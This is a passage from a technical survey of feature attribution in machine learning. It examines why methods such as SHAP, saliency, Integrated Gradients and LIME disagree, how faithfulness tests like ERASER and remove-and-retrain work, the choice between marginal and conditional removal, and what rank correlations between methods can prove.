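When Krishna and colleagues showed people two conflicting explanations, many chose neither and said it depends. They were arguably right, because saliency measures the effect of tiny changes to a word, while a Shapley value measures the average effect of adding it. A low rank correlation between the two therefore does not necessarily mean that either ranking is wrong.

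### Five choices behind a score

Sarpong and Commey develop this argument by listing five choices that can determine an attribution. The value function in the first row is v(S) in the Shapley formula, the output assigned to a set S of features that are present.

| Choice | What it settles | Examples of methods it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | what it means for a feature to be absent | SHAP, Kernel SHAP |
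| Baseline | which input to compare with the actual one | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP |
| Path | which inputs to pass through on the way from the baseline | Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | which altered inputs count as nearby | LIME, leave-one-out |
| Conservation rule | what to pass back through the network | DeepLIFT, LRP |

Their main example is the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients follows the points (α, α). The slope for each input is α, which averages 1/2, so the scores are (1/2, 1/2). With a baseline of (1, 0), x₁ never changes and x₂ rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of 1, so the scores are (0, 1). Only the baseline has changed, and the scores still sum to 1. The first result compares the input with a case where both factors are missing, and the second compares it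 with a case where only x₂ is missing.

Changing the path has a similar effect. Suppose the baseline is (0, 0) again, but x₁ rises to 1 before x₂ rises. Raising x₁ doesn't change the output while x₂ is 0, so the scores are (0, 1). If x₂ rises first, they are (1, 0). Averaging the scores from these two paths gives the Shapley values, (1/2, 1/2).

Sarpong and Commey therefore don't count dependence on the baseline as a defect in itself. They object only when researchers don't state their baseline or when they present their scores as the only correct ones. They conclude that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the two methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution: "Disagreement under different choices reflects ..." Their list should also include the conservation rule, because DeepLIFT's Rescale and RevealCancel rules can give different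 scores with the same baseline.

For investigating a disagreement, they propose four steps:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare the value functions and baselines.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing its scores with a run that uses more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps have not accounted for it.

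The conflict between SHAP and saliency over the nap review goes no further than the second step, because saliency has no baseline. The third step would detect a GradientSHAP ranking that is wrong because of too few draws. Neely and colleagues gave Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT the same baseline, so if the integral was accurate, the low agreement between these methods on film reviews probably remains at the fourth step. The protocol then classifies the disagreement as substantive but doesn't specify which ranking to use.

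### Eight methods as linear approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight methods with very different origins do the same kind of calculation. Each one approximates the model f near the input x₀ with a linear model g, and uses the weights of g as the scores:

g* = the linear g that minimizes the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) over ξ

Here ξ is a random change to the input, and its distribution defines the neighbourhood. The loss ℓ measures how badly g matches f on the changed inputs. Some methods fit g to the outputs of f and others fit it to the gradients of f. When g is fitted to gradients, the best weights are the average gradient over the neighbourhood, because an average minimizes the squared distance to a set of values.

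| Method | Changed inputs | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | x₀ plus vanishingly small noise | gradients |
| SmoothGrad | x₀ plus larger noise | gradients |
| C-LIME (LIME with continuous noise) | x₀ plus larger noise | outputs |
| Input times gradient | x₀ multiplied by a number just below 1 | gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | x₀ multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | gradients |
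| Leave-one-out | x₀ with one feature set to zero | changes in output |
| LIME | x₀ with random features set to zero, weighted by closeness | outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | x₀ with random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | outputs |

DeepLIFT does not fit this scheme, and neither does DeepSHAP when it uses DeepLIFT's rules, because their scores can depend on a network's wiring as well as on the function it computes. Saliency in its usual form doesn't fit either, because it takes absolute values, which can't represent a negative weight.

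Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least d in some other neighbourhood. To prove this, they find the input where the explanation differs most from the model and choose a neighbourhood that stretches from x₀ to that input.

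For example, take f(x) = x² for x between −1 and 1. The tangent at x = 1 is the line 2x − 1, which is almost exact near 1 but gives −3 instead of 1 at x = −1. The best straight line for the whole range is the constant 1/2, whose largest error is 1/2, so every line is off by at least 1/2 somewhere. The theorem doesn't show whether the neighbourhood where an approximation fails is one that matters, and it is trivial for a linear model, where d is zero.

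Their experiments are more useful for someone choosing a method. In one, they trained a network to predict countries' life expectancy from 20 features, and used each method to explain its predictions for 100 test points. They then changed the features each method had ranked lowest, which should have had little effect on the prediction. The methods based on removal or on scaling the input did best when these features were set to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when random noise was added instead. Han and colleagues conclude that the type of change used in an evaluation determines how well each method performs.

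Han and colleagues also suggest choosing a method that returns the model's own weights when it explains a linear model. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do this for continuous features, while the other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. They therefore recommend the first three for continuous data and removal methods for binary data. None of the eight methods makes general changes to discrete features, such as replacing one category with any of several others.

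Removing a continuous feature can fail to reveal its effect. If f(x) = sin(πx) and x is 1, the output is zero whether the feature is kept or set to zero, although it reaches 1 at x = 0.5. But for a linear model, multiplying a weight by a value is a valid attribution. The weight on a loan applicant's income shows how much one more dollar would change the prediction, while the weight times the income shows how much the whole income contributes compared with having none. The rule favours people who want to know the effect of one more dollar.

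### Disagreement from masking and from interactions

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreements between feature-removal methods to two sources. One is masking, the choice of what replaces a removed feature: a fixed baseline, values drawn from the data regardless of the other features, or values that fit the features that remain. The other is interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. A method can ignore a feature's interactions, or count them in part or in full.

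The function x₁x₂ at (1, 1) shows all three treatments. With a baseline of zero, adding x₁ on its own changes nothing, so its "pure" effect is 0. The Shapley value gives x₁ half of the interaction, or 1/2. Leave-one-out gives x₁ the whole interaction, because setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 1.

Herbinger and colleagues prove that when two such methods use the same masking, the difference between a feature's two scores is a weighted sum of the interactions that involve the feature. Sarpong and Commey's principle is therefore too strong. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value make different choices, but if their scores differ for the same baseline, the model must contain an interaction.

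GRANITE is also the name of their procedure for finding groups of inputs on which the explanations agree. They illustrate it with the model

f = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄

where x₁ averages zero and x₂ is equally likely to be −1 or 1. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, with values from the data as replacements, x₁ has a pure effect of 0, a Shapley value of 1.5 and a full effect of 3. If the analysis includes only inputs with x₂ = 1, the term 3x₁x₂ becomes 3x₁, and all three scores are 3. Splitting the data by x₃ similarly removes a disagreement about masking, because x₄ depends on x₃ in the data. The procedure finds such splits in the way a decision tree does. It tries many possible cuts, keeps the one that reduces disagreement most, and repeats this within each part.

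Herbinger and colleagues tested the procedure on models that predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. For a model made of many small decision trees, one split reduced the disagreement between pure and full effects to 30 percent of its original size. Three levels of splits, which create at most eight regions, reduced it to 4 percent. The disagreement over masking fell to 11 percent. The splits for interactions also showed that the effect of the hour had looked inconsistent because the model predicts rush-hour peaks on working days and an afternoon peak on other days.

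The procedure works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working days and weekends. If the effects change smoothly, it may need so many regions that the result is hard to read. The experiments used only tabular data, and the two sources don't cover every disagreement between gradient-based methods.

The methods can also agree within a region and still miss a feature's importance. Among inputs with x₂ = 1, x₂ never varies, so all three methods give it a score of zero. Yet when x₁ is 1, changing x₂ from 1 to −1 would change the term 3x₁x₂ from 3 to −3. The scores don't show that x₂ matters, though a reader could still learn this from the definition of the region.

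### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that many methods can be no better than guessing for some common questions, even when the methods agree. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, the method must score each feature as if that feature's function were the whole model.

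Suppose a user wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves by up to δ from its current value and the others stay fixed. The user has two possibilities in mind, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls", and must choose between them by looking only at the attribution. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct choice among all models with the first behaviour. Sensitivity is the same for the second. The theorem states that

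specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

for every way of turning scores into a choice. Someone who ignores the scores and flips a coin already achieves a sum of 1.

The theorem assumes that the feature can take values outside the neighbourhood of width δ and that the baseline sometimes lies outside it. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as reasonably large ReLU networks can.

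Two models with a single input show why the theorem holds:

A(x) = x

B(x) = 1.5x − 2.5 relu(x − 0.8)

Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. Both models output 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each. But A is rising at x = 1 and B is falling. If x is a loan applicant's savings and the output is a lender's rating, saving a little more raises the rating under A but lowers it under B. The general proof similarly keeps any chosen behaviour near the input fixed and changes the function further away until the score takes any desired value. With more features, linearity allows the proof to treat each one separately.

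In the proof of this theorem, all complete and linear methods give the same score to the same model. The theorem therefore does not show that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, although Sarpong and Commey describe it that way. For A and B, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley value agree perfectly, but none of them shows whether the applicant should save more.

The gradient does, since it is 1 for A and −1 for B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always be used to tell whether a model is sensitive to sufficiently small changes. But the score of 1 is also informative, because losing all the savings would lower the rating by 1 under either model. The gradient of B would suggest that losing them raises the rating.

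The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be better behaved than B. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with an average-case result for the models axⁿ − x, where a is random. For a range of baselines, the sign of a complete and linear score gives the wrong direction for the slope at x = 1 in more than a quarter of cases.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range, and recorded whether increasing it raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted these effects about as well as random guessing in almost all experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. The problem is therefore not confined to artificial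 models. But the experiments tested only small changes, so they are weak evidence of how well the scores predict the effect of removing a feature.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that common explanations reveal nothing beyond the prediction itself unless the user can assume that the model is simple or robust. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model on many changed inputs. In their example, a watermark covers ten pixels and the model's output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs are then enough to test whether a 5 percent change in those pixels moves the output by more than 1 percent, with a detection rate above 90 percent and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

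### Which question the user has

The view that each method correctly answers its own question explains a good deal of disagreement, but it can be used to defend almost any method, because any procedure correctly answers the question of what it outputs. The defence is meaningful only if someone can state the question without naming the method. DeepSHAP can then be criticised wherever its ranking differs from that of the Shapley values it estimates. Guided Backprop is harder to defend, since Han and colleagues found no meaningful place for it among approximations of a model.

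For x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, five questions about x₁ have the following answers.

| Question about x₁ | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How steeply does the output respond to a small change? | gradient | 1 |
| How much does the output fall if x₁ alone goes to zero? | leave-one-out | 1 |
| How much does x₁ add to the baseline on its own? | pure effect | 0 |
| How much does x₁ add on average over both orders? | Shapley value | 1/2 |
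| How much of the rise from the baseline belongs to x₁ if both inputs rise together? | Integrated Gradients | 1/2 |

An experimenter can check any of the first three answers by making one change to an input. The Shapley value is an average and, as with the two occurrences of "great", does not match the effect of any single change. People who want to divide credit among the inputs may have good reason to prefer an average, but anyone who wants to predict the effect of changing x₁ needs to know the state of x₂.

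An average can also hide an effect completely. Consider

h(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

at (1, 1), again with a baseline of zero. Adding x₁ first raises the output by 1, and adding it second lowers the output by 1, so its Shapley value is zero. Integrated Gradients gives zero as well. But setting either input to zero while the other stays at 1 raises the output from 0 to 1.

People make decisions based on such scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. That inference is safe if the criteria don't interact, but if they interact as the inputs of h do, dropping one could change the result substantially despite its score of zero. A researcher who plans to drop a single criterion needs to know the effect of dropping it while the others stay in place, which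 leave-one-out measures directly.

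## The view that only an intervention shows causal importance

Causal importance is about what happens when a feature changes, so some researchers trust a ranking only after changing the features and measuring the effect. Such a test can show that a ranking is wrong. If a convincing heat-map ranks "great" first but removing the word doesn't change the output, then "great" had no effect on its own.

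Testing every combination of features would take too long, as it does for exact Shapley values. Researchers therefore treat a ranking as a prediction about which feature changes will most affect the model's output, and test it with a few changes.

### Removing or keeping the top-ranked words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two such checks for text classifiers. Let r be the highest-ranked words in a text x, and let m be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted for the full text:

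comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A faithful ranking should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the words the model relied on should lower its confidence, and low sufficiency, because those words alone should keep its confidence up. DeYoung and colleagues set r to the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words in turn and average the results. They also test random rankings, because a drop of 0.1 means little without knowing how far confidence falls when random words are removed. Their results for film reviews are below, with a measure of how well each ranking matched human annotations.

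| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Match with annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME did best on both checks but matched the annotations only slightly better than chance. For pairs of sentences, however, LIME did best on all three measures, and the top words by attention were less sufficient than random words (0.583 against 0.487).

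Which method an intervention supports can also depend on how many words the experimenter removes. In the three-word function from earlier, one "great" adds 1, a second adds nothing and "movie" adds 0.3. Saliency ranks "movie" first, while DeepLIFT ranks the two occurrences of "great" first.

| Check | Saliency's ranking | DeepLIFT's ranking | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, top word | 0.3 | 0 | saliency |
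| Comprehensiveness, top two | 0.3 | 1.0 | DeepLIFT |
| Sufficiency, top word | 1.0 | 0.3 | DeepLIFT |
| Sufficiency, top two | 0 | 0.3 | saliency |

Deletion and insertion curves avoid the need to choose how many features to remove. For a deletion curve, researchers remove features one at a time in ranked order and plot the output after each step. A small area under the curve is good because it means the output fell early. For an insertion curve, they start from an empty input and add features in the same order, and a large area is good. Deleting words in DeepLIFT's order gives outputs of 1.3, 1.3, 0.3 and 0, while saliency's order gives 1.3, 1.0, 1.0 and 0. The areas are 0.75 and 0.88, so DeepLIFT does better on deletion, as it does on insertion. But the area summarizes several experiments, and saliency's order is still better for a single removal.

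### Retraining after removal

These checks run the model on altered inputs unlike those it was trained on, and that alone can sharply reduce its accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) took an image classifier with an accuracy of 76.68 percent and replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each test image with a constant. Accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. But when they trained the same kind of network from scratch on images altered in this way, it reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still in the altered images, and the original network had failed largely because it wasn't trained on images like them.

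Their alternative, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), has three steps:

1. Train a network and compute attribution scores for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of pixels with the average value of each colour channel.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better ranking. Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. Without retraining, removing features lowered accuracy quickly even when they followed the worst possible ranking, but with retraining, accuracy held until they began to remove the informative features.

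On three large image datasets, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did worse than a random ranking. They seemed to work when Hooker and colleagues skipped the retraining. Two methods that combine gradients from several noisy copies of the image, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better than random.

The drawback is that the scores were meant to explain the original network, but this test measures the accuracy of new ones. Suppose two features are always equal and the original model uses only one of them. A correct ranking puts that feature first. After it is removed, a new model can learn to use the other, so accuracy stays the same and the correct ranking gets no credit. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect accuracy to drop sharply once all the copies are gone. That drop would reveal the redundancy but not which copy the original model used.

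They also argue that if accuracy does drop, the removed pixels very likely mattered to the original model. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give a counterexample. Each image has two pixels set by independent coin flips, and the correct label is the value of the first pixel. An attribution method marks one of the two pixels, depending on some property of the model, and is equally likely to mark either. ROAR removes the marked pixel, so the label can still be read off half the time. Ignoring the method's output and always marking the first pixel means the label can never be recovered. That is the best possible ROAR result, even though the marks no longer depend on the model.

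The principle behind this example is the data processing inequality. A processing step that uses only the attribution map, and not the model or the data, can't add information about the model. Song and colleagues tested two such steps, a Gaussian blur and a filter that replaces each score with the highest one nearby. On three image datasets, the blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the filter in 74. For ROAD, a variant of ROAR intended to reduce such distortions, the numbers were 78 and 76. Some of the improvements were small.

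A blur can make a noisy map more accurate without adding information, just as averaging can improve noisy measurements, so blurring alone would not prove that the benchmark is at fault. A comparison of two random rankings is stronger evidence. On photographs of birds, Song and colleagues removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area. With half of the image removed, retrained networks reached 71 percent accuracy for single pixels and 28 percent for the rectangle. With 90 percent removed, the accuracies were 62 and 5 percent. Neither ranking contains any information about the model, but neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can fill in scattered gaps but not a large hole. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, so part of these two methods' lead may come from the shape of what they remove.

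### Inputs the model never learned to handle

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) rejects the usual reason for retraining. An input is out-of-distribution if it does not come from the distribution of the training data. The paper argues that when a trained model loses confidence on such an input, there is no doubt that replacing the features caused the change. The question of what the output would have been if the model had trained on such inputs is about a different model.

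Hase and colleagues object to these inputs for a different reason, which is that people expect an attribution to reflect what a model learned from its data. Suppose a language model has been trained to classify single words as positive or negative, and an experimenter explains a prediction by replacing the word with a mask token and subtracting the two outputs. The model never saw the mask token during this training, so its output for the token depends largely on things like the random starting weights. Every explanation therefore includes an arbitrary number. They argue that the measured effect is different from what people think they are learning, not that it is false.

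They compared five ways of removing words: blocking the model's attention to them, replacing them with the mask token, deleting them, setting their embeddings to zero, and averaging over likely substitutes. As a rough measure of how unusual the resulting inputs were for a model, they recorded how much accuracy fell when random words were removed. Accuracy fell least with blocked attention and the mask token. Zero embeddings were up to 10 points worse on short film reviews. Averaging over substitutes was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, although it might be expected to produce the most natural text.

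Their solution is counterfactual training, in which each training batch contains every text twice, once complete and once with most of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on incomplete texts. The differences between the removal methods they retested almost disappeared.

Faithfulness scores also changed a great deal. Hase and colleagues searched for good explanations by drawing random sets of words, running each through the model and keeping the set with the best score. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the comprehensiveness of the sets they found fell from 55.8 points with ordinary training to 31.6 with counterfactual training. On the sentence pairs of SNLI, sufficiency worsened from −1.5 to 15.4. Comprehensiveness may have fallen because the ordinary model's score partly reflected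 its response to unusual inputs, or because a model trained on fragments can use the remaining words when some are missing. Training on fragments can't explain the worse sufficiency, since it should make a model more confident about them. The ordinary model's confidence when given only a few isolated words was probably due in part to how it happens to respond to unusual inputs.

This crude search also beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, with a similar amount of computation. If the sufficiency score defines a good explanation, then there is little reason to use an attribution method instead of searching directly for a set of words that scores well.

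Some newer models are trained on inputs with missing words. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to reconstruct words masked at random. The share of masked words ranged from none to all, so the model learned that a mask means "no information here", and masked inputs are familiar to it. This does not settle whether an experimenter should mask a word or replace it with another.

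### How the replacement changes the conclusion

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much that choice matters for seven language models. They kept the 20 percent of words that a method ranked highest and removed the rest, either by deletion or by retrieval infill. Retrieval infill replaces the removed words with words from other texts in the dataset, excluding any that would give away the label. Each time, they compared the top words with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random selections that preserve less of the original prediction than the top words do, so a useless ranking should score about 50 percent.

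| Model, scores and dataset | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, attention, sentence pairs | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.2, gradient, sentence pairs | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.2, attention, long film reviews | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, attention, sentence pairs | 77.3 | 77.5 |

For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, attention was slightly better than the gradient under deletion and far worse under infill. On long reviews, infill gave the higher win rate for most models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that cutting most of a long text degrades it severely, while infill keeps its natural length. Gaps this large are exceptions, and the median gap for attention over the 21 combinations of model and short-text dataset was 1.7 percentage points.

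Basu and Chakraborty say that comparing with random selections cancels the effect of strange inputs, but a gap of 44 points shows that it can't cancel everything. Deletion also tests only whether the top words support the prediction in isolation, while infill tests whether they outweigh unrelated content. An explanation can therefore pass one check and fail the other without any measurement error.

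The comparison with random selections is still a useful safeguard. Under deletion, 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, dataset and attribution method had win rates below 50, which Basu and Chakraborty call anti-faithful. The term is too strong for most of them, since 16 of the 18 had win rates of about 39.5 or higher, but those rankings were still no better than guessing. In three models, the win rate had practically no correlation with how well the top words matched human annotations, so nobody could have identified the good explanations by how plausible they looked.

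In images, the replacement can have a meaning of its own. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* examines a network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images. It replaces one patch of an image at a time and records how the predicted probability of water changes in the rest of the predicted water area. The five replacements are the lowest pixel value in the channel, the average value of the background, a random value typical of the surroundings, a patch from another image, and the patch's own pixels in shuffled order.

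Water reflects little of the radar signal back to the satellite, so it looks dark in the image. Replacing dry land with the lowest pixel value therefore creates a false pond, and the maps made this way gave land high scores and water lower ones. Shuffling the pixels in a patch keeps its brightness but destroys its edges, so the maps made with shuffled pixels highlighted the shoreline. With the background average, the results depended on the scene. In one group of images with large bodies of water, water counted against the prediction of water. In another such group, water counted in favour and the background counted against.

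The study then used deletion curves to check which maps were faithful, and ran into the same problem. Random noise, a common replacement in such tests, made the network predict water everywhere. The final version of the test replaces water with average background and background with average water. It measures the Dice score, the overlap between predicted and true water, which is 1 for a perfect match. With maps based on the lowest pixel value, the score stayed near 0.8 for much of the deletion, and the area under the curve was typically above 0.7. With maps based on the background average, the result again depended on the scene. Where these maps ranked water first, the score fell to about 0.3 after 10 to 30 percent of the patches were removed.

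The study concludes that maps which rank water above background are closer to the network's logic. This conclusion partly follows from the test's design. According to the published formula, the Dice score covers the whole predicted water area, including patches the test has already replaced, so turning a patch of water into background directly lowers the score. The maps were designed to exclude this direct effect and measure only a patch's influence on the rest of the water, so a map could describe that influence correctly and still do badly in the test.

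### Marginal and conditional removal

Replacing a feature with values from the data seems less arbitrary than replacing it with a constant, but it leads to a dispute about which values to use. The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ from Janzing and colleagues, whose two inputs always match in the data, shows what is at stake. Suppose the inputs are two database fields in which a bank records whether an applicant owns a home, and half of the applicants do. The Shapley values for a homeowner, (1, 1), depend on how one defines v(S), the output when only the features in S are present. There are two common definitions:

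- marginal: keep the features in S and average the output over the other features' values in the whole dataset
- conditional: average the output only over cases in which the features in S have the observed values

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| v(neither field) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| v(x₁ only) | 1 | 1 |
| v(x₂ only) | 1/2 | 1 |
| v(both fields) | 1 | 1 |
| Score of x₁ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Score of x₂ | 0 | 1/4 |

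The definitions differ in the third row. Under the conditional definition, knowing that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is also 1, so x₂ gets half of the credit even though the model never uses it.

Janzing and colleagues consider the conditional result a mistake. They distinguish an applicant's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. An applicant's actual home ownership determines both fields, but an experimenter can overwrite one and leave the other alone. Overwriting the fields in S does not affect the remaining fields, so these keep their usual distribution, as in the marginal definition. The argument requires only that the inputs cause the output, not any knowledge of causal relations in the world.

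Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an approximation that is easier to compute. Others then tried to approximate the conditional averages more closely. Janzing and colleagues argue that this makes SHAP worse, because the marginal averages are the correct ones to use.

The case for conditional removal is that marginal removal uses combinations that never occur, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0. Training data say nothing about how a model should treat them. Consider a second model:

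f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂)

For every real applicant, the term in brackets is zero, so the two models agree. But the marginal scores for (1, 1) are now 5.5 for x₁ and −5 for x₂, because the second model's output is 11 for the impossible input (1, 0) and −10 for (0, 1). The conditional scores are still 1/4 each. A bank officer who wants to understand decisions about actual applicants might reasonably find the conditional scores more informative.

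The marginal scores still describe the second model correctly. If a clerk updates one field and forgets the other, the output will jump to 11 or −10. Conditional scores can't reveal this danger, and they can't distinguish a model that uses x₁ from one that uses x₂. Janzing and colleagues have the better argument about causal importance. But changing one input on its own often produces the unfamiliar inputs that Hase and colleagues warn about. This problem disappears if the features are independent, and Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions then agree.

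### A cause of the output and a cause in the world

A perfectly measured effect on the output can still mislead someone who reads it as a fact about the world. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a blood test for diabetes, taken by a patient who has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. Measured glucose G follows the equation

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise. In the example, 15 percent of patients have diabetes and breakfast has no influence on who does.

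A good model should still use C, because C indicates how much of the glucose came from breakfast. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 10, as in the example, a glucose value of 130 means a 57 percent chance of diabetes if C was 50, but only 21 percent if C was 60. So C has causal importance for the model's output, and a higher C lowers the prediction. C's Shapley values show the same negative relationship. A reader could take this to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

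The negative relationship is an example of collider bias. A collider is a variable with two or more causes, like glucose here. The causes may be unrelated, but they become related among cases with the same value of the collider. If two patients both have a glucose value of 130, the one who ate much more is less likely to have diabetes.

Martin and Haufe propose a modified Shapley value, cc-Shapley, to remove this bias. In the usual formula, they replace the effect of adding feature Xⱼ to a set S with

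E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

where E is the expected value and do(S) means that someone sets the features in S by intervention instead of observing them. If someone fixes glucose at 130 by hand, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes. Knowing C then gives no information about Y, so C gets a score of zero. Glucose still gets a positive score when it is high, because Martin and Haufe observe the feature they are scoring and intervene only on the others.

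That score does not make glucose a cause of diabetes, because in the equation diabetes raises glucose. An older proposal, do-Shapley, also intervenes on the feature being scored, and it gives both features zero because neither causes diabetes. cc-Shapley instead measures whether a feature is informative about the outcome, excluding the associations that colliders create.

In a second simulated example, the features are glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index (BMI). The ordinary Shapley values of a high BMI were negative, as if being overweight reduced the risk of diabetes, while its cc-Shapley values were positive. Martin and Haufe also used real measurements of eight proteins to predict the amount of one called PKA. Another protein, PKC, had a slightly positive relationship with PKA when considered alone. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, and cc-Shapley restored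 the positive relationship.

To calculate these scores, a researcher has to know which variables cause which and assume there are no hidden common causes. The method also requires fitting two new models for every combination of a feature and a set of other features, so in its current form it is practical only for small problems. Because these new models predict the outcome Y from the data, the scores do not describe the model that a hospital may already be using. Breakfast gets a cc-Shapley score of zero even if the hospital's model relies on it heavily. To find out whether a wrong entry for breakfast could change a patient's diagnosis, a doctor has to change the entry and run the hospital's model again.

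## What a low or high rank correlation can prove

Measuring interventions takes many runs of the model, so researchers may want to use agreement between methods instead. Suppose we have chosen which intervention matters, such as deleting one word at a time, and its effects would put the words in one true order without ties. Let t be Kendall's tau between methods A and B's rankings of the same words, and let a and b be their taus with the true order. We can't know a or b without the measurements, but t limits which values they can take together.

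### Two bounds

The Kendall distance between two rankings is the share of pairs of features that they put in opposite orders. Without ties, it equals (1 − τ)/2. Cicirello (2019), in *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance*, notes that it obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to B is never more than the distance from A to a third ranking plus the distance from there to B. This is because any third ranking must contradict A or B on each pair that they order differently. With the true order as the third ranking,

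(1 − t)/2 ≤ (1 − a)/2 + (1 − b)/2

which rearranges to the first bound:

a + b ≤ 1 + t

The distance from A to the truth is also at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to the truth, and the same holds with A and B exchanged. This gives the second bound:

|a − b| ≤ 1 − t

In the nap review, SHAP and saliency put six of the ten pairs of words in opposite orders, so their tau was −0.2. By the first bound, their taus with the true order add up to at most 0.8. The table shows the results for four possible true orders.

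| True order, most important first | SHAP's tau | Saliency's tau |
|---|---|---|
| great, movie, a, for, nap | 1 | −0.2 |
| nap, movie, great, for, a | −0.2 | 1 |
| great, movie, nap, for, a | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| for, a, nap, great, movie | −0.4 | −0.4 |

A low rank correlation between two attribution methods rules out only that both are good. Either one could still be perfect, both could be mediocre, or both could be worse than a random order.

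Both bounds hold for every example, so they also hold for averages of a, b and t over the same examples. On DistilBERT, the mean tau between attribution methods was about 0.11. Two methods with that mean tau disagree on 44.5 percent of pairs, and one of them is wrong on each of those pairs. The weaker method is therefore wrong on at least half of those, or 22.25 percent of all pairs, so its mean tau with the truth is at most 0.555.

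This quantifies the remark by Neely and colleagues that at most one of their methods could be near the ideal. But their average leaves out closely related pairs such as DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP. That pair's tau on the Quora questions is 0.60, so both methods could have a tau of about 0.80 with the ideal. The results therefore allow more than one method to be near the ideal, provided they belong to the same family of related methods.

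The ceiling of 0.555 is also a best case, because two methods can both reach it only if they never make the same mistake. If their mistakes were unrelated, t would on average equal the product of the two methods' taus with the truth, so two equally good methods with a t of 0.11 would each have a tau of only 0.33 with the truth.

### Shared mistakes

At t = 1, the two methods are equally accurate. On the BiLSTM's short film reviews, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had a tau of 0.87, so their taus with the truth differ by at most 0.13, but both could still be excellent or both terrible. The 0.87 would be strong evidence for both methods if their mistakes were unrelated, but they probably share many mistakes because they use the same baseline and similar calculations.

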